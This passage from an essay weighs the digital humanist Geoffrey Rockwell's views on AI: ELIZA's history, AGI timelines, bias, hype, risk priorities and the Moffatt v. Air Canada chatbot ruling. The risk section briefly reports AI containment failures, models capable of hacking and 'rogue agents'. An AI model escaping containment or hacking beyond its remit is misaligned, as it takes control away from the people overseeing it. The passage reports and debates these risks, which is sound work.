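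Shrager calls this a hypothesis, and some evidence goes against it. The historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum, wrote that he intended ELIZA to simulate or caricature a therapist's conversation. Weizenbaum also never ran the experiments, although researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation. But the 1966 paper dates from closer to the events than the interview does, and it at least supports the view that research was one of his aims.

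If so, accidents of distribution did much to make ELIZA "the first chatbot". Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a company near MIT, wrote his own version from the published paper, and it spread through the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers were reaching the shops, a hobby magazine printed a short version by Shrager. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 versions by 13 features. Cosell's version kept the whole design, but those for home computers typically lost the memory and the ranking of keywords, so many people met a simpler ELIZA than Weizenbaum's. ELIZA became famous largely through the copies people could get, which also supports the view that ChatGPT succeeded because people had access to it.

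Rockwell's connection between Turing and ELIZA still holds after this revision, because Weizenbaum made it himself. He reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". But he was asking what people would come to believe about the machine, whereas Turing had asked how well a machine could play the imitation game. Weizenbaum's question is close to the one in Rockwell's historical work, so Shrager's account of ELIZA arguably suits that work better than Rockwell's own description of it as an early chatbot.

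The line from ELIZA to ChatGPT is weaker as a history of technology, since one program follows a script and the other learned from text. In 2024 Shrager thought language models did about as badly as ELIZA when a user referred back to earlier parts of a conversation, but current models can follow long exchanges. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, argues that the important difference between people and machines remains, because people build mutual understanding in an open world and machines cannot. If she is right, Rockwell is too generous when he calls exchanges with chatbots dialogue. His classroom proposal could still work, since it requires only that the student think better.

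The most secure connection between the two programs is how people respond to them, but there is little early evidence about those responses. In the late 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of conversations with ELIZA and a similar program, but he never published the work.

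## Interviews and lectures: what he says about present AI capability and risk

### The interview of December 2023

Rockwell gave his fullest statement on current AI in his interview with Fyshe, which Amii published on 4 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. He began by warning that his thoughts on language models "vary from day to day as I play with them". He disagreed with people who took the models as a sign that AGI was very close and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow. He was "not particularly worried" about the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can keep up.

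Rockwell was concerned with more immediate ethical problems than alignment, which means making sure that a superintelligence pursues the aims people want it to. Models tend to reproduce the biases in their training data, and this does more damage when organizations use them in ways outsiders cannot see. His examples were a government office and a bank working out someone's credit score. He wanted people to benefit from the "extraordinary advances" in the field while keeping some transparency and accountability.

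He also worried about manipulation. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had tried to aim advertisements at individual voters, and Rockwell thought someone could now do the same with dialogue, which would be more convincing. A chatbot can respond to each objection as it comes up, whereas an advertiser has to guess what will persuade a reader. Rockwell admires the same adaptability in Plato's dialogues. He cited no measurements of how persuasive chatbots were.

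In the interview, Rockwell assesses what AI systems can do, says whether he thinks they understand, and ranks the risks. Evidence about one of these may not affect the others.

### How close AGI was

Rockwell neither defined AGI nor gave a date, so his judgement is hard to check. The definitions in use that autumn differed widely. Matsakis (2023), in *OpenAI has quietly changed its ‘core values’*, quotes OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, used a less demanding one, "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker".

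In 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The education researcher Stephen Downes recommends a history of AI that starts with McCulloch and Pitts's account of how artificial neurons could perform logical operations and ends with this proof (Downes 2026, *From the First Artificial Neuron to the Riemann Hypothesis*).

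A median co-worker could not have produced that proof. AGI also requires breadth, so a single theorem doesn't show that it has arrived. But the proof is strong evidence against the view, held in 2023, that AI was a long way from doing the hardest intellectual work. Rockwell could reply that he only denied that the models of the time were a sign of AGI, and his wording allows this. But the leading systems of 2026 are direct successors of the chatbots he was discussing, and those chatbots now look like a better sign of AGI than he thought.

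### Understanding, and the words for it

Fyshe asked Rockwell whether "think" and "understand" were the right words for what language models do. He answered that once people had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", "the cat was out of the bag". He thought computer scientists were aware of the problem but the public, and perhaps even philosophers, were not. He hoped better AI literacy would help.

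The linguist Emily Bender traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. Rockwell seems more resigned to the term. His own newspaper material suggests that language likening machines to minds was in public use earlier than he said, since the *Globe and Mail* printed "Junior Electronic Brain" four years before McCarthy's proposal.

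Rockwell's claim about understanding is fairly modest. He said that a language model does not understand what you write "the way you understand it", which allows for some other kind of understanding and for almost any level of ability. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), a position paper, makes the related claim that models make words and people make meaning. The Riemann proof does not refute either position.

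In 2023 a listener could easily have taken Rockwell's remark about word prediction as a reason to expect little from these systems. The proof shows that this inference was wrong. If a machine can settle a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, and do so without understanding it as they do, then the lack of humanlike understanding is a poor guide to what machines can do or how much harm they could cause. The AI literacy Rockwell asks for would have to include this point, or people could underestimate the systems.

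### Remarks on hype

Rockwell's clearest comment on hype predates ChatGPT by several years. In an essay on the ethics of turning human life into data, written soon after the 2016 US election, he and Berendt discussed the enthusiasm for big data and for products such as IBM's Watson. "Needless to say we have heard this before", they wrote, recalling promises that personal computers and the internet would spread democracy, that social media would do so in the Middle East, and that the Internet of Things would be valuable. They still expected significant advances from big data, but thought people would identify the real opportunities only by continuing to ask critical questions.

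This is a good reason to distrust promises about what a technology will do for society. It is less useful for judging forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because the internet's failure to spread democracy has no bearing on whether a computer can prove a theorem.

He returned to the subject in October 2023, in posts on Bluesky. Rockwell (2023) mentioned that he had been reflecting in his blog on the "core values" on OpenAI's careers page, where AGI now came first and anything that did not help with it was "out of scope". According to Matsakis, in September the company had asked employees to be audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. The new values were "AGI focus", "Intense and scrappy", "Scale", "Make something people love" and "Team spirit".

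A few days later Rockwell read the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen counts academics among the enemy. Rockwell remarked that its description of academics' sins could equally describe venture capital. He also noted that Andreessen had quoted the Futurist manifesto of 1909, which called for glorifying war and "contempt for woman".

These remarks are scattered and do not form a theory of hype. Rockwell does not explain in either the essay or the posts how to tell hype from a sound forecast, or how hype affects the people who build the systems.

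OpenAI has since changed its language again. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the company published new principles in April 2026 that give AGI less weight than it had almost a decade earlier. OpenAI put AGI at the top of its values when its systems were weak by today's standards, and played it down in the year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A company's vocabulary, like a newspaper's "electronic brain", is better evidence of how people want to present a machine than of what the machine can do.

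### Which risks to put first

Rockwell's ranking of risks was part of an argument already under way in Edmonton. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Nicole Janssen of AltaML, an AI company in the city, told a reporter that she had paid it little attention because it was "so outlandish" (Snyder (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). Others in Canadian AI argued that apocalyptic warnings would slow down the rules the technology needed. Rockwell was milder than Janssen, saying that superintelligence was not the problem "right now" rather than that the fear was absurd.

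People who prioritize the risk of losing control of AI have a good reply that holds even if AGI was far off in 2023. A bank can correct a biased credit model and compensate the people it turned down, but if people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, they might never get the chance to correct anything. Alignment research and international agreements take years, so anyone who waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late. The argument also doesn't depend on machines understanding as people do, since a system only has to be good at pursuing a harmful aim. Even a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would justify a lot of early work.

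This view has gained prominent supporters. In 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public backing and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 statement, explained in an interview with Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) why AI can behave badly and described his work on a system with no hidden agenda.

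Events in 2026 made loss of control look less remote. In October, Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that, after several failures to contain AI systems, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues had asked for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default. A month earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the world would need AI "to protect against rogue agents in real time" and called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. Bengio is a university professor with no AI product to sell, so he lacks the commercial reasons a company may have to make its products sound powerful.

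Those who share Rockwell's priorities can answer that present harms are already documented and that people can act on them without a forecast. Rockwell and Berendt describe Dishfire, a surveillance system revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks. It reportedly gathered close to 200 million text messages a day and automatically extracted data about people. Dishfire was not a language model, but it is an example of the secret, large-scale government use of automated systems that Rockwell fears. Rules requiring governments to disclose such uses would be worth having whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

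That is a convincing case for working on present harms, but it gives no reason to delay work on other harms. Rockwell's low ranking of alignment in 2023 seemed to rest partly on his view that AGI was not close, and the results of 2026 have weakened that view. His case for transparency never depended on it. Since 2025 he has sat on a research council that advises on AI safety, so he presumably thinks the larger risks deserve study, though his membership doesn't show how he ranks them.

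### Who answers for a chatbot's words

Rockwell introduces his lecture "Responsible AI and the Digital Humanities" with a dispute over an airline ticket. A customer had relied on Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot had told him. Responsible AI is an approach to AI ethics concerned with who must answer for a system and what duties they have when they build or use it.

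Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt flew both ways at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

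*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is his interpretation of the airline's argument, not a quotation from it.

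Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

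So an organization that offers a chatbot to the public is responsible for what it says, at least in a case like this one. Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot understood anything. The ruling is narrow, though, and other courts do not have to follow it. The tribunal works online and handles certain claims of up to $5,000, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, and no software supplier was a party to the case.

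The ruling also depends on "reasonable care", which is harder to define for a language model than for a script like ELIZA's. A company can read every reply in a script before the public sees it, but a language model composes new replies, so a later tribunal may have to decide how much testing is enough.

Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot. Someone a bank turns down because of a hidden score has nothing similar to show a tribunal, and may not know a machine was involved. Mistakes in the hidden uses that worried Rockwell in 2023 are therefore harder to put right than a chatbot's, even when the law is clear about who is responsible.

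In the rest of the lecture, Rockwell planned to cover how governments such as Canada's are putting Responsible AI into practice, what philosophers have written about moral responsibility, and how digital humanists can use AI responsibly. His earlier slides on Google's Duplex suggest why he would want to go beyond official principles. In them he cited the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's argument that AI developers, unlike doctors, lack shared aims, established professional norms and strong legal accountability, so agreement on principles can hide serious disagreement. Rockwell proposed an ethics of care, which means asking who has a stake in a system, how to care for them and what responsibility continues afterwards. Air Canada's response to Moffatt would fall short of this, because the airline meant to fix the chatbot but left the customer out of pocket.

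### The 2026 keynote in Taiwan

Rockwell's abstract for his keynote at DADH 2026, a digital humanities conference in Taiwan, begins with humanists' scepticism about the value and safety of AI. He mentions concerns about whether frontier models, the most advanced ones, are safe to use "given the number of recent hacking events". He names no events, so he could mean hacking by models, as in the October letter, or attacks on the models themselves. He also mentions concerns about what happens to knowledge when people hand cognitive tasks to AI, especially research and writing. But he sees significant opportunities for research, and wants to persuade humanists to take part and bring their "practices of care and repair" to the challenges ahead.

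| Occasion | Main worries | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Webinar, 2021 | Bias from training data | Care and repair of digital archives |
| Interview, December 2023 | Bias, hidden uses, manipulation through dialogue | Transparency, accountability, AI literacy |
| Conference session, 2025 | Job losses, "cognitive atrophy" | "AI fluency" |
| Keynote abstract, 2026 | Safety of frontier models, handing over research and writing | Humanists' involvement, with care and repair |

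The 2025 entry comes from a summary in Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell, Empowering Minds, Upper Bound 2025* (2025). Rockwell shared that session with Philip McRae of the Alberta Teachers' Association, so the phrases in the summary may not be his own.

In 2023 Rockwell talked mostly about what governments, banks and propagandists might do to people with AI. By 2026 he was also concerned about what scholars might lose by using it themselves. That concern is compatible with the classroom use of chatbots he had proposed in The Conversation, because a student who edits the answers critically still does part of the task.

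In the abstract, he does not say he has changed his mind about what he told Fyshe, and he does not mention AGI, superintelligence or alignment. The difference may be partly due to the audience, since digital humanists have more reason to ask about research and writing than about credit scores. He writes that "there are concerns", which leaves unclear how far he shares them, although he promises to outline some of the dangers himself.

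"Care and repair" is an older idea of his, which he applied to digital archives in the 2021 webinar at Linnaeus University because faults in an archive can spread to any system trained on it. Humanists can correct a catalogue or a badly transcribed text in a collection they look after, but not a frontier model that a company runs on its own servers. Repair there would mostly have to mean checking the model's output and improving the records used to train the next one.
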